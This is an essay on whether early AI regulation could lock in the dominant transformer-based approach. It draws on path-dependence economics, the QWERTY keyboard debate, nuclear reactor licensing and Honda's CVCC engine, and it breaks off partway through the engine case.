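# How early regulatory choices can foreclose alternative approaches to AI

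## What is the dominant approach to AI, and what would it mean for a rule to foreclose others?

Regulatory foreclosure happens when a legal rule makes one way of building a technology illegal, or so expensive or slow to develop that it is no longer a serious option. The risk is greatest while a technology is young, because a rule can favor one design before engineers know which works best. By the time governments began writing binding rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in the early 2020s, most of the field's money and talent had gone into one approach, very large neural networks that learn from text and other data. Rules that suit these networks may suit other methods badly, some of which might turn out to be safer or cheaper.

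### How the leading systems work

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers tune until the outputs match examples. Most of today's leading systems derive from the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Earlier language networks processed tokens one at a time and carried forward a running summary. A transformer relates each token directly to all the earlier ones through a mechanism called self-attention.

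For every token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

output(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here q is the query of token t, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the length of the key. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, credit this mechanism with making highly parallel training possible, since the network can process all positions in a passage at once. They also note that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so ten times the text needs about a hundred times the comparisons. They add that the model must keep the keys and values of everything so far in memory while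 it writes.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in text containing trillions of tokens. Developers track the pretraining loss, the average of −log p over text held back from training, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, so a loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens. A pretrained model is good at continuing text but not especially good at following instructions, so developers train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that has to pass tests, and the training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

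Many companies now run the result as an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes the pattern in software development: agents plan a change, carry it out, run the tests, evaluate the results and use them to choose the next step. The dominant approach, then, is to pretrain a transformer, train it further with reinforcement learning and, often, build an agent on top.

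Scale matters because the approach improves predictably with more computation, a link that *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) calls one of the best-supported findings in machine learning. Engineers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on floating-point numbers. A common rule of thumb for transformers is six FLOP per parameter per training token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of training frontier models has grown by a factor of about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, the cost rises roughly eightyfold in five years.

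Better algorithms have the opposite effect. Kembery cites an estimate that language-model training becomes twice as efficient every 8.4 months, with a wide interval of 5.3 to 13 months. The same amount of FLOP can therefore train a more capable model each year, even as the leading developers spend more.

### Dosi's idea of a technical paradigm

The usual terms for describing a field that has settled on one way of working come from the economist Giovanni Dosi. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), he borrowed the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn's history of science and defined a technological paradigm as a shared model for solving a particular set of technical problems, which draws on certain scientific principles and certain materials. Progress within a paradigm follows a trajectory, a fairly regular path of improvement on the problems that the paradigm highlights.

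*Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) offers a later restatement that is easier to apply. In this account, a paradigm contains a body of knowledge, much of it tacit and held in people and routines; a shared sense of how to do things and how to improve them; and a basic artefact that practitioners refine over time. The paper's example of an artefact is the aeroplane, which engineers improve in speed, range, take-off weight and wing load. In AI, the artefact is the large pretrained network. The tacit knowledge includes how to keep a training run stable across thousands of chips, and progress means lower loss and higher benchmark scores. Kembery uses Dosi's idea in this way, calling the paradigm "Big Compute", and includes in it the surrounding industry of a few firms with large, visible data centres.

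Cimoli and Dosi also argue that learning is local and cumulative, so engineers mostly search near the techniques they already use. A lagging firm may fail to adopt a better technique even when it has the blueprints, because "it does not know how to do it". They add that changes in relative prices do little to redirect technical progress within a paradigm, but that a persistent shock to prices or demand is likely to have irreversible effects on which of several competing paradigms spreads. A regulation that raised the cost of one method for many years would be such a shock, although Cimoli and Dosi were writing about economic development and did not discuss AI or safety law.

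According to a summary by the STEPS Centre, a research centre on technology and development, Dosi concedes in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* that the parallel between science and technology may be tenuous, and he offers no model for predicting which paradigm will win. The concept can describe how a field settles on one paradigm, but it cannot establish that a neglected alternative would have done better.

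### AI converged before the rules arrived

Conference papers show roughly when the field turned to language models. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Papers with a language-model keyword stayed below 340 a year through 2022, under 4% of the total. In 2025 there were 3,720, about 19%. Machine translation, once a central topic at the main conference on language processing, peaked there in 2019 and has been flat since 2022.

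| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer |
| 2020 | OpenAI presents GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| August 2023 | China's interim measures on generative AI services take effect |
| August 2024 | The European Union's AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | OpenAI previews o1, a model that learned by reinforcement learning to reason at length |
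| August 2025 | The first EU duties on providers of general-purpose AI models apply |

The transformer came eight years before those EU duties. Firms can react to a draft before it becomes law, but the European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had no duties for general-purpose models. AI-specific law is therefore a poor explanation of why the field chose this approach. Law may still affect how hard the approach is to leave.

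Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, offered a different explanation in 2020, which she called the "hardware lottery": a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, whatever its merits against rival ideas. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) applies this argument to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. The key concepts of deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s, but they worked at scale only in the 2010s, when data had become plentiful and graphics processors, originally developed for video games, were widely available. Deep learning's success then attracted investment in more data and infrastructure, which strengthened its position further. The transformer seems to have benefited from existing hardware in the same way, since it replaced step-by-step reading with calculations that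 a graphics processor can do all at once.

Klinger and colleagues also tried to measure whether AI research was getting narrower, in work first circulated in 2020. They downloaded 1.84 million articles posted to the preprint repository arXiv up to August 2020 and picked out the AI papers by subject category and vocabulary. They used an algorithm that groups words by how often they occur together to sort the abstracts into 750 topics, and discarded 193 of these as generic or unreadable. They computed diversity in three ways. Balance measures how evenly papers are spread over topics. The Weitzman measure adds up the distances between topics and ignores how many papers each one has. The Rao-Stirling measure combines the two by summing pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ over pairs of topics, where p is a topic's share of the research and d is the distance between the pair.

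Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017, while the Weitzman measure moved more smoothly and levelled off earlier. Three checks, using a different definition of AI, a different topic model and an equal number of papers from each year, gave broadly similar results, with a decline at the end in some versions. The main result is therefore that diversity levelled off while the number of papers grew very rapidly, and the word "narrowing" in the title describes only part of this. Topics linked to symbolic methods, which represent knowledge as explicit rules and logic, lost share to computer vision and language.

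In the same data, companies work on a narrower range of topics than everyone else. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly sampled 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without, and the company papers were less diverse on every measure. A regression on 188 organisations gives weaker support. The coefficient for being a company was negative in all twelve versions that used balance or Rao-Stirling diversity, but it was more than twice its standard error in only three. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities, including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, so commercial pressure cannot fully explain the narrowness.

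A newer and much larger study finds a sharper break in the same year. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) extracted the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract in 7.18 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025, then computed a Gini coefficient, the standard measure of inequality, over each year's keywords. It was flat until 2017 and then climbed from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. Inequality in citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69. Of the 918,862 times a researcher switched subfield, 54% were moves into AI.

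Lu and colleagues conclude that a winning paradigm uses up the variety from which its successor would have to come. Their data provide good evidence that attention has gathered around the dominant approach, but much weaker evidence that variety has been lost. The study measures keywords rather than architectures, and it covers all of computer science, where AI's share of papers rose from 40% to over 55% in the same period. That shift could increase keyword inequality even if AI itself stayed as varied as before. By their own count, AI also pulled further ahead of other fields in producing new terms after each breakthrough.

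### Hybrids, state-space models and diffusion

The variety of designs within the dominant approach has been growing. Because attention takes so much computation and memory on long texts, developers turned to layers that carry a fixed-size state, a compressed summary of the text so far that each new token updates. Linear attention does this by rewriting the attention formula, while state-space models, such as the Mamba family, use equations from the study of dynamical systems. In both, memory use stops growing with the text, but the model loses the ability to look up a particular earlier token. Hybrid models consist mostly of these layers and keep a few attention layers for exact lookup.

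*Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, in the newsletter Interconnects, traces the interest back to December 2023 and lists hybrids from Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Nvidia and IBM. The layer counts below show how far the shift has gone. They come from three collections of notes by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka: *hybrid attention*, *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (2026) and *LLM Architecture Gallery*. The last column leaves out layers that do not mix information between tokens.

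| Model | Fixed-state layers | Attention layers | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 36 | 12 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48 | 16 | 25% |
| Kimi Linear | 20 | 7 | 26% |
| Kimi K3 | 69 | 24 | 26% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 | 6 | 21% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 | 8 | 17% |
| Ling 2.5 | 7 for each attention layer | – | 12.5% |

These are all open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers of the leading closed models mostly do not publish their architectures, so outsiders cannot tell how common hybrids are among them. Tan and colleagues compared eleven high-performing open-weight models and found that lookup of individual tokens still plays a role. State-space layers have spread mainly in models that also use attention.

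Text diffusion departs further from the standard approach. An ordinary language model writes one token after another, while a diffusion model starts from noise or blanks and refines many positions together over several passes, which makes it fast. The blog youngju.dev (2026) traces the technique from a theoretical paper in 2021 to DiffusionGemma, an open-weight model released in 2026. Inception Labs, which sells the best-known commercial example, reports in *Introducing Mercury 2.5* that the model generates 1,107 tokens per second, that dozens of enterprises use the previous version in production, and that its quality is comparable to that of the large laboratories' cheaper models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. The market is real but small, and its models are less capable than those at the frontier.

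Hybrids are not a separate paradigm on Cimoli and Dosi's criteria, because they use the same data, pretraining objective, reinforcement learning and chips as transformers, and their developers judge them by the same benchmarks. An engineer who knows how to train a transformer can move to a hybrid without starting again. Diffusion comes closer to being a separate paradigm because it changes what the model learns to predict. But *Mercury*, by Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues, describes diffusion models that are built on the transformer, and they still need large amounts of data and computation. It makes most sense to treat both hybrids and diffusion models as variants of the dominant approach.

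Kembery instead treats small, open and decentralised models as an emerging "Proliferation" paradigm, even when the underlying network is a familiar kind. That is reasonable if the industry around the technology matters most.

How serious the risk of foreclosure looks depends partly on where the line between a paradigm and a variant is drawn. If hybrids and diffusion models are separate paradigms, the market is already producing alternatives at a good pace and worries about foreclosure look exaggerated. If they are variants, their success is little evidence of how methods without a giant pretrained network will fare, such as systems that reason over explicit rules or probabilities. Those methods need different skills, and often different tools and measures of success, and they are the ones to which a badly drawn rule could do lasting damage.

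### Three tests of foreclosure

A rule forecloses an alternative when the alternative was at least plausibly viable, the rule worsened its prospects relative to the dominant approach, and repealing the rule later would not restore those prospects.

The first question is whether an approach was viable, because many technical ideas fail for reasons unrelated to the law. Evidence of viability includes working prototypes, good results on small problems, or a sound argument that the method would improve with investment. The standard has to be lower than proven success. Lu and colleagues point out that neural networks spent decades as a minority programme that an earlier consensus had largely discarded. An assessor in 1995 who asked for state-of-the-art results would have rejected them. The drawback of a low standard is that almost any enthusiast can call a project plausible.

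A rule that treats every developer alike can still put some approaches at a relative disadvantage. If a safety assessment costs every developer €5 million, it takes 0.05% of the budget of a company with a €10 billion programme, but half the budget of a group with €10 million to spend on an unfamiliar method. Judging this harm requires a comparison with what would have happened without the rule, rather than with the past. Symbolic methods were already losing share in Klinger and colleagues' data, which end in 2020, so a further fall after 2025 would not by itself show that the AI Act had harmed them. Showing that would require signs that the fall had become steeper, or that particular projects had stopped because of the law.

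A rule forecloses an approach to AI, rather than just burdening it, when the effect is irreversible. If developers return to the approach soon after the rule is repealed, the rule only delayed it, though that may still be harmful. Lasting damage comes from losing the tacit knowledge that Cimoli and Dosi describe, as teams disperse, students choose other subjects, and suppliers stop making the tools. Lu and colleagues give an extreme example from outside technology policy. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from the mainland, its people lost bone tools, fishing and cold-weather clothing over the following millennia. In formal models, such losses result from a shrinking pool of people to learn from.

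Unpopularity alone does not meet the third condition. Neural networks, for example, survived long neglect because a few researchers kept working on them, and they revived when suitable chips appeared for unrelated reasons. That condition is the hardest of the three to check in advance, since nobody can observe the effect of a repeal that has not happened.

These conditions exclude several other problems that are also called lock-in. A hospital that cannot move its records out of one company's software is locked in to a supplier, but a rival supplier may well sell the same kind of transformer. Value lock-in is the fear that AI systems, or the people who control them, will fix one set of moral or political commitments in place for a very long time, which could happen under any architecture.

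Lock-in by the market alone is the case most similar to foreclosure by a rule. Klinger and colleagues describe how high fixed costs favour a design that already has users, how wider adoption makes that design more attractive to the next adopter (economists call this increasing returns), and how no single firm captures enough of the benefit to pay for maintaining a second option. All of this can happen without legislation, in which case the second condition fails. Real cases will often be mixed, with a rule reinforcing a position the market had already made strong, and then the useful question is how much the rule added.

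Four kinds of government action could add that weight in AI:

- Compute thresholds impose legal duties on models whose training used more than a set amount of FLOP, so they bear most on methods that need a great deal of computation.
- Technical standards lay down how a developer can show that a system is acceptable, and a test that suits one kind of system may make little sense for another.
- Liability rules decide who pays when a system causes harm, which can make an unfamiliar design riskier to sell if courts measure care by what the rest of the industry does.
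- Government purchasing and funding give the chosen designs revenue and practical experience that their rivals have to find elsewhere.

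## When does an early lead become hard to reverse?

Economists call a process path dependent when earlier events change which later outcomes are likely or possible. This can lead to lock-in, where switching away from the current technology costs more than any single actor will pay, even if another might serve better. A compute threshold, a technical standard or a purchasing policy might lock in one approach to AI, depending on how much each new adopter gains from earlier ones and how early the rule is introduced.

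### Two technologies and a queue of adopters

The best-known model of the process comes from *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a 1983 working paper by the economist W. Brian Arthur that led to a much-cited journal article in 1989. In the model, users replace their old equipment one at a time, choosing whichever of two technologies, A or B, offers them the greater benefit at that moment, and they keep what they choose. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and nobody can predict the order in which they arrive.

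Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, a survey of the field, gives a version with simple numbers. Type R users get 10 from A and 8 from B, and type S users get 8 from A and 10 from B. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to what it pays the next one. If a and b are the numbers of earlier adopters, the payoffs are:

- Type R: 10 + 0.1a from A, 8 + 0.1b from B
- Type S: 8 + 0.1a from A, 10 + 0.1b from B

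An S user gives up B for A when 8 + 0.1a is greater than 10 + 0.1b, which happens once A leads by more than 20 adopters. Likewise, an R user gives up A for B once B leads by more than 20. Until then, each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Once either technology leads by 21, both types choose it and its lead can only grow. Both technologies start equally far from that point, so each wins half the time. It takes an average of 21 × 21 = 441 adopters for one of them to reach a lead of 21, by a standard result for random walks.

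Accidents of timing decide the outcome only because returns increase, meaning that adoption makes a technology more attractive. Arthur also considers the opposite case, in which adoption makes a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric power uses up the best dam sites. Users then tend to choose whichever option is behind, and the market settles near an even split regardless of the order in which they arrive. In an intermediate case, where the gains from adoption level off, both technologies can survive.

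### What a rule does to the odds

As an illustration that is not in Arthur's paper, suppose a rule reduces every adopter's benefit from B by 1 unit. S users then start with 9 from B and switch to A once A leads by more than 10. R users start with 7 from B and switch to it only once B leads by more than 30. So A wins once it leads by 11, while B must lead by 31. In a fair random walk, the chance of reaching one limit first is the distance to the other limit divided by the sum of the two distances, so A wins with probability 31/(31 + 11) = 31/42, about 74%. The rule removes a tenth of S users' initial benefit from B, and it cuts B's chance of winning from 50% to about 26%.

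Repeal moves both limits back to 21. If A leads by d adopters at that point, B's chance of winning is (21 − d)/42.

| A's lead at the time of repeal | B's chance if the rule stays | B's chance after repeal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 50% |
| 5 | 14% | 38% |
| 10 | 2% | 26% |
| 15 | 0% | 14% |
| 20 | 0% | 2% |
| 21 or more | 0% | 0% |

While the rule is in force, everyone chooses A once its lead reaches 11, and each new adopter then adds one to that lead. After ten more adopters, the lead is 21 and repealing the rule no longer has any effect. Earlier repeal helps B, but it does not erase the lead A gained under the rule.

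The same rule has much less effect if it comes late. If B already leads by more than 30, everyone keeps choosing B and the rule only costs them money. If A already leads by more than 20, A would have won anyway. While the contest is still open, the rule raises A's chance of winning by about 24 percentage points, but the contest is less likely to be open the longer a legislature waits. Arthur likewise concludes that a small subsidy cannot revive a technology the market has already excluded, that a large one may drive out the current leader, and that a deliberate push works best at the outset. A push at that stage would work just as well if it were accidental.

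The model assumes that users cannot wait or plan ahead, and that nobody owns either technology or can cut its price. It explains how a modest cost could have a permanent effect, but does not estimate how close AI is to any such limit.

### Which increasing returns exist in AI?

Increasing returns come mainly from learning, scale, complementary tools and expectations. All four seem to be present in AI, though much more among the firms that build the systems than among the people who use them.

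Learning is probably the clearest example of how an early lead becomes hard to reverse. As people gain experience with a technology, they make it better and more reliable, and in AI much of that experience is tacit. Published papers and open-weight models spread some of it to rival firms, which weakens the leading company's advantage but strengthens the approach they all share.

A training run costs the same however many people use the model, so a large user base spreads the cost and brings in revenue to fund the next run. Models also improve predictably with more computation, but that improvement doesn't depend on adoption. A larger transformer would have a lower pretraining loss even if nobody else used transformers. The return to adoption comes from revenue, and it becomes more important as frontier runs get more expensive.

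Complementary tools are the chips, software and skills that work best with a particular design. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) calls this need for parts of a system to fit together "technical interrelatedness". Hybrid and diffusion models can use nearly everything built for transformers, but a system that reasons over explicit rules can use much less, so leaving the dominant approach altogether is harder than switching between its variants.

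Expectations can have the same effect as an actual lead. David points out that a system may win merely because buyers expect it to. Chip designers, students and investors in data centres commit years ahead, so their beliefs about which approach will last help decide which one does.

The effect that fixed the width of railway tracks seems weaker in AI. A railway gains directly when its neighbours use the same gauge, because trains can run between them. A chatbot user gains little when other people use the same architecture, and could put the same question in ordinary English to any system able to answer it. Popularity also has a drawback, since heavy demand for chips and electricity raises their price. These are reasons to expect weaker lock-in in AI than in railways, but they are not measurements of it.

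### When the leader can also influence the rules

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that politics is also prone to increasing returns, perhaps more so than markets. Groups that hold authority can use it to change the rules in their favour, other people adapt their plans to the existing rules, and politics lacks the competition and prices that can quickly expose a bad rule.

In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) applies a similar idea to technology. Following a model by the economist Joshua Gans, he assumes that society learns about AI's harms mainly by using it. Meanwhile, the industry gains political strength, so policymakers may be unable to act by the time they know what to do. That strength depends on how many votes the industry can deliver, how sympathetic the public is, how much money it has, and where its voters live. He cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became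 the largest political contributor in the 2024 US election cycle, as a warning.

Callander argues that the first firms in a market are also the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for standards that favour their own technical approach. Later entrants know this and stay close to the established approach so that nobody can turn regulation against them. The threat of an unfavourable rule could therefore discourage an alternative even if no such rule ever passed. Callander adds that political lock-in is pure waste because, unlike lock-in through learning, it doesn't bring a better product.

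Suppose, again as an illustration, that in Arthur's model the first technology to lead by 11 adopters obtains a rule that lowers the payoff from adopting its rival by 1 unit. That lead is then enough to win. Each technology still has an even chance of winning, but the contest lasts 11 × 11 = 121 adopters on average instead of 441, so the choice becomes permanent after about a quarter as much experience with the technologies.

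Callander presents an argument without data, and AI firms do not all want the same rules. The political scientist Kathleen Thelen objects to applying keyboard-style models to politics. She thinks they overstate both how open the possibilities are at the start and how fixed the path is afterward, since institutions keep changing. A legislature can also amend a law directly, which it cannot do with the habits of a million typists.

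### The QWERTY keyboard

Much of the dispute about lock-in began with typists' habits. In David's account, the inventor Christopher Sholes arrived at something close to the QWERTY layout while trying to stop his machine's metal typebars from jamming. The United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs without typebars soon appeared, and some had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

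Touch typing arrived late in the decade, and its teachers used Remington's QWERTY machines from the beginning. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and learners chose the layout they expected to find in offices. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so Remington's main rivals began to offer QWERTY between 1895 and 1905. David concluded that competition had led the industry to standardise too early "on the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout reportedly paid for itself within ten days.

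The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis looked for that evidence and, in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), reported virtually no support for the view that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. *Typing Errors* (1996), their popular version in *Reason*, explains what was wrong with the Navy study. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak improved by 75%, while 18 retrained on QWERTY improved by 28%. But the study measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first and last test scores, and the QWERTY group's from the averages of its first four and last four tests, which made the QWERTY gain look much smaller. August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the Dvorak keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies and, by one account, ran the experiment himself.

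A better test in the 1950s, for the US General Services Administration, favoured QWERTY. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak. They then improved more slowly than ten typists of matched skill who practised on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis add that rival keyboards had a fair chance in the 1880s, when most offices buying a typewriter had no typist yet, and that typists using other layouts won speed contests.

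The origin of the layout also looks less accidental than it once did, because QWERTY was close to the best available for the machine it served. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay counted how often typing *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington would have made neighbouring typebars strike in succession, which risked a jam. This would have happened about once every 860 words with QWERTY, once every 27 with Dvorak and once every 14 with an alphabetical layout.

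Puffert, who assisted David's original research, thinks the critics refuted the large claims for Dvorak and seem to be right that switching would cost more than it is worth. But he thinks they never addressed David's main mechanism, the early teaching of touch typing on QWERTY, or showed that rival manufacturers offered comparable training at the time. Puffert also cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. The keyboard is decent evidence that a design can outlive its original purpose, since jamming typebars disappeared long ago, but poor evidence that the resulting losses are large.

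### Three degrees of path dependence

In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argued that the debate had mixed up three different claims:

| Degree | What happened | Was there a remediable error? |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasts, but does no harm | No |
| Second | The choice proves inferior, but nobody could have known this at the time, or changing it costs too much | No |
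| Third | A better option was known and achievable, and people still failed to take it | Yes |

They think only third-degree path dependence is a market failure that could justify intervention, and they doubt that it is common. They criticize another of Arthur's examples, in which all users have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to each new user, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, while B is worth 4 plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter. Each new user chooses A because it is worth more at that moment. A hundred users would get a total of 1,495 from A, but they would have gotten 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

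Liebowitz and Margolis reply that it matters whether anyone knows these numbers. If nobody does, the choice of A is unlucky but not an error anyone could have corrected. If somebody does, that person can buy the rights to B, pay early users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones. B's owner can outbid A's owner because B creates more value in total. Harmful lock-in therefore requires someone to know which option is better and still fail to profit from it.

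Their main example is the video recorder. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 and had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years. The VHS format reached American shops in the summer of 1977 with a larger cassette and up to four hours of recording, and it outsold Betamax within months. Buyers preferred VHS, so Betamax's early lead did not protect it. Puffert notes that feedback also helped VHS, since suppliers backed it partly because they saw others doing so, and rental shops later stocked more films for the format with more users.

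David answered the critics several times. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) objects that the argument from profit is circular, because the sceptics assume that markets correct their mistakes and then infer that any surviving arrangement cannot be a mistake. What is profitable for an individual firm, given past events, may differ from what would be best for everyone. He also asks why only one side should carry the burden of proof, when the sceptics have not shown that actual outcomes are close to the best possible. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, he argues that the policy implications are subtler than his critics presume.

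The stronger reply for a young technology, which Puffert traces to a 1987 article by David, is that lock-in may happen so fast that nobody has yet learned what the alternatives are worth. Liebowitz and Margolis would classify this as second-degree path dependence and see no market failure. A regulator about to write a rule is in a different position, because the choice is still open and the regulator can know that this information is missing.

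### Evidence of a remediable error

The critics' scepticism is about markets. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims that private markets lock in inferior options, but wrote that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Legal rules are one such context, and the market's usual remedies work less well there. An investor who believes in technology B can pay early users to cover a compliance cost of 1, but cannot pay to make an unlawful product lawful.

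The case closest to third-degree path dependence involves regulation. In the mid-twentieth century, British railways still moved coal in small, antiquated wagons. The historian Peter Scott, cited by Puffert, estimated that large modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% a year. But mines and other private owners held many of the wagons, and the law required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The savings would also have come only after most of the fleet had changed, so no railway could profit by going first. Nationalising both the railways and the mines after the Second World War removed the obstacle, and the old wagons were soon replaced.

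Even this case is incomplete, because Scott did not work out whether the benefits would have covered the cost of changing the law earlier. Scott did find that few customers benefited from the small wagons, which another historian had defended as convenient for small deliveries.

A convincing case in AI would need the same kind of evidence. The alternative would have to perform better than the dominant approach after comparable investment, by enough to cover the cost of switching. Records from the time would have to show that developers or officials knew this and had a workable way to act on it. The case would also have to explain why no company took the opportunity, ideally with a comparison that isolates the rule's effect, such as a country without the rule where the alternative attracted investment.

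A third-degree error requires that somebody knew the alternative was better, so a rule can foreclose a plausibly viable approach without being that kind of error. Most unconventional approaches to AI are too undeveloped for anyone to know whether they are better. If early regulation does eliminate one, the loss will probably be of the second degree, and there may never be enough evidence to say how large it was.

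## Have regulators closed off technologies before?

The evidence that regulation has shut out better technologies is mixed. Critics of regulation often cite nuclear reactors, car engines, coal-fired power stations and gene-edited crops as examples. Alternative reactor designs, however, lost mainly to one that the US Navy had paid to develop, before licensing rules mattered much. The car engine that lost did poorly on one of the pollutants that Congress wanted to cut.

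### Light water's head start in nuclear power

A reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away and, in most designs, a moderator to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Ordinary water absorbs some neutrons, so these reactors need enriched uranium. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer, so a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium. Gas-cooled reactors use carbon dioxide or helium as the coolant and usually graphite as the moderator.

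In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan used the history of these designs to illustrate Arthur's model of competing technologies. Light water dominated the market for power reactors even though, Cowan wrote, it was reputed to be inferior. Cowan attributed this to a head start. The Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and funded light water, and its first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. The first large American civilian plant, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, grew out of the same naval work. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, light water had operating experience, trained engineers and suppliers.

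deLeon (1979), in *Advanced Technology and Public Policy*, compared reactor development in six countries and also described the American commercial reactor as largely an outgrowth of the submarine programme. He adds a political reason why such a lead lasts. A government that has spent heavily on a technology tends to keep funding it, because stopping would cost jobs and mean admitting failure.

It is much less clear that the losing designs were better. A light-water core produces a lot of heat in a small space, so the fuel can melt within hours if cooling fails, while a large graphite core heats up slowly. But graphite reactors have their own dangers, and in 1957 the core of one, a British military reactor at Windscale, caught fire. In the Canadian heavy-water design, a loss of coolant briefly increases the reactor's power.

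Gas-cooled reactors have a poor cost record. Britain began building its gas-cooled Dungeness B station in 1965, but it didn't supply electricity until 1983. A helium-cooled plant at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado closed in 1989 after a decade of frequent breakdowns. Heavy-water reactors did better, and Canada exported its own to several countries, including South Korea and Romania.

France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light-water reactors in 1969, and Britain ordered a light-water station in the 1980s. Both decisions fit Cowan's account, since most of the world's reactor experience was by then with light water, but they would look the same if light water had simply been the better choice. deLeon warns against judging these programmes by one measure, because governments wanted prestige and exports as well as cheap electricity.

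Licensing rules then reinforced the lead of light-water reactors. The main set, Part 50, dates from 1956, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC ready to roll out new fast-track licensing for emerging nuclear technology* (2026). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) acknowledges that it and its predecessor developed the existing requirements mainly for light-water reactors.

The 1974 rule on emergency cooling, for example, caps the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel at 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) during an accident. That makes sense for uranium pellets inside zirconium-alloy tubes, but some molten-salt reactors dissolve their fuel in the coolant and have no tubes. The developer of such a reactor had to seek exemptions and agree on substitute criteria with a regulator that bills applicants for its staff's time. This was slow and expensive, but possible. In December 2023 the commission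 approved construction of Hermes, a test reactor cooled by molten salt, under the old rules.

In 2019, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to write licensing rules that would suit any reactor design. The new rule, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, seventy years after Part 50. It is optional, and the older licensing routes remain open, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The commission expects Part 53 to reduce duplicated reviews and says it could "significantly reduce the time and cost" of new reactors. It is too early to tell whether that will happen. Even if it does, light-water reactors will still have fuel factories, trained operators and decades of safety data, which a new licensing rule cannot provide for other designs.

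### Honda's lean engine and the three-way catalyst

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide, unburned hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides by 90% within about five years. The National Academies note that the Act allowed any technology and that nobody knew in 1970 how to achieve the cuts. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler argued that the cuts were impossible.

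Honda, then a small, recent entrant to the car market, found a way to prevent much of the pollution inside the engine. Petrol needs about 14.7 times its weight in air to burn completely. Extra air leaves less carbon monoxide and, within limits, less unburned fuel. It also keeps the flame cooler, which reduces nitrogen oxides. But such a lean mixture is hard to ignite.

*Honda Motor Company's CVCC Engine* (Abernathy and Ronan, 1980) explains how Honda solved this. The engine fed a very rich mixture, about 4 to 1, into a small separate chamber around the spark plug. The rich mixture burned quickly and lit a lean one, about 20 to 1, in the main cylinder. Since the rich mixture made up about 5% of the charge, the engine ran at roughly 17 to 1 overall.

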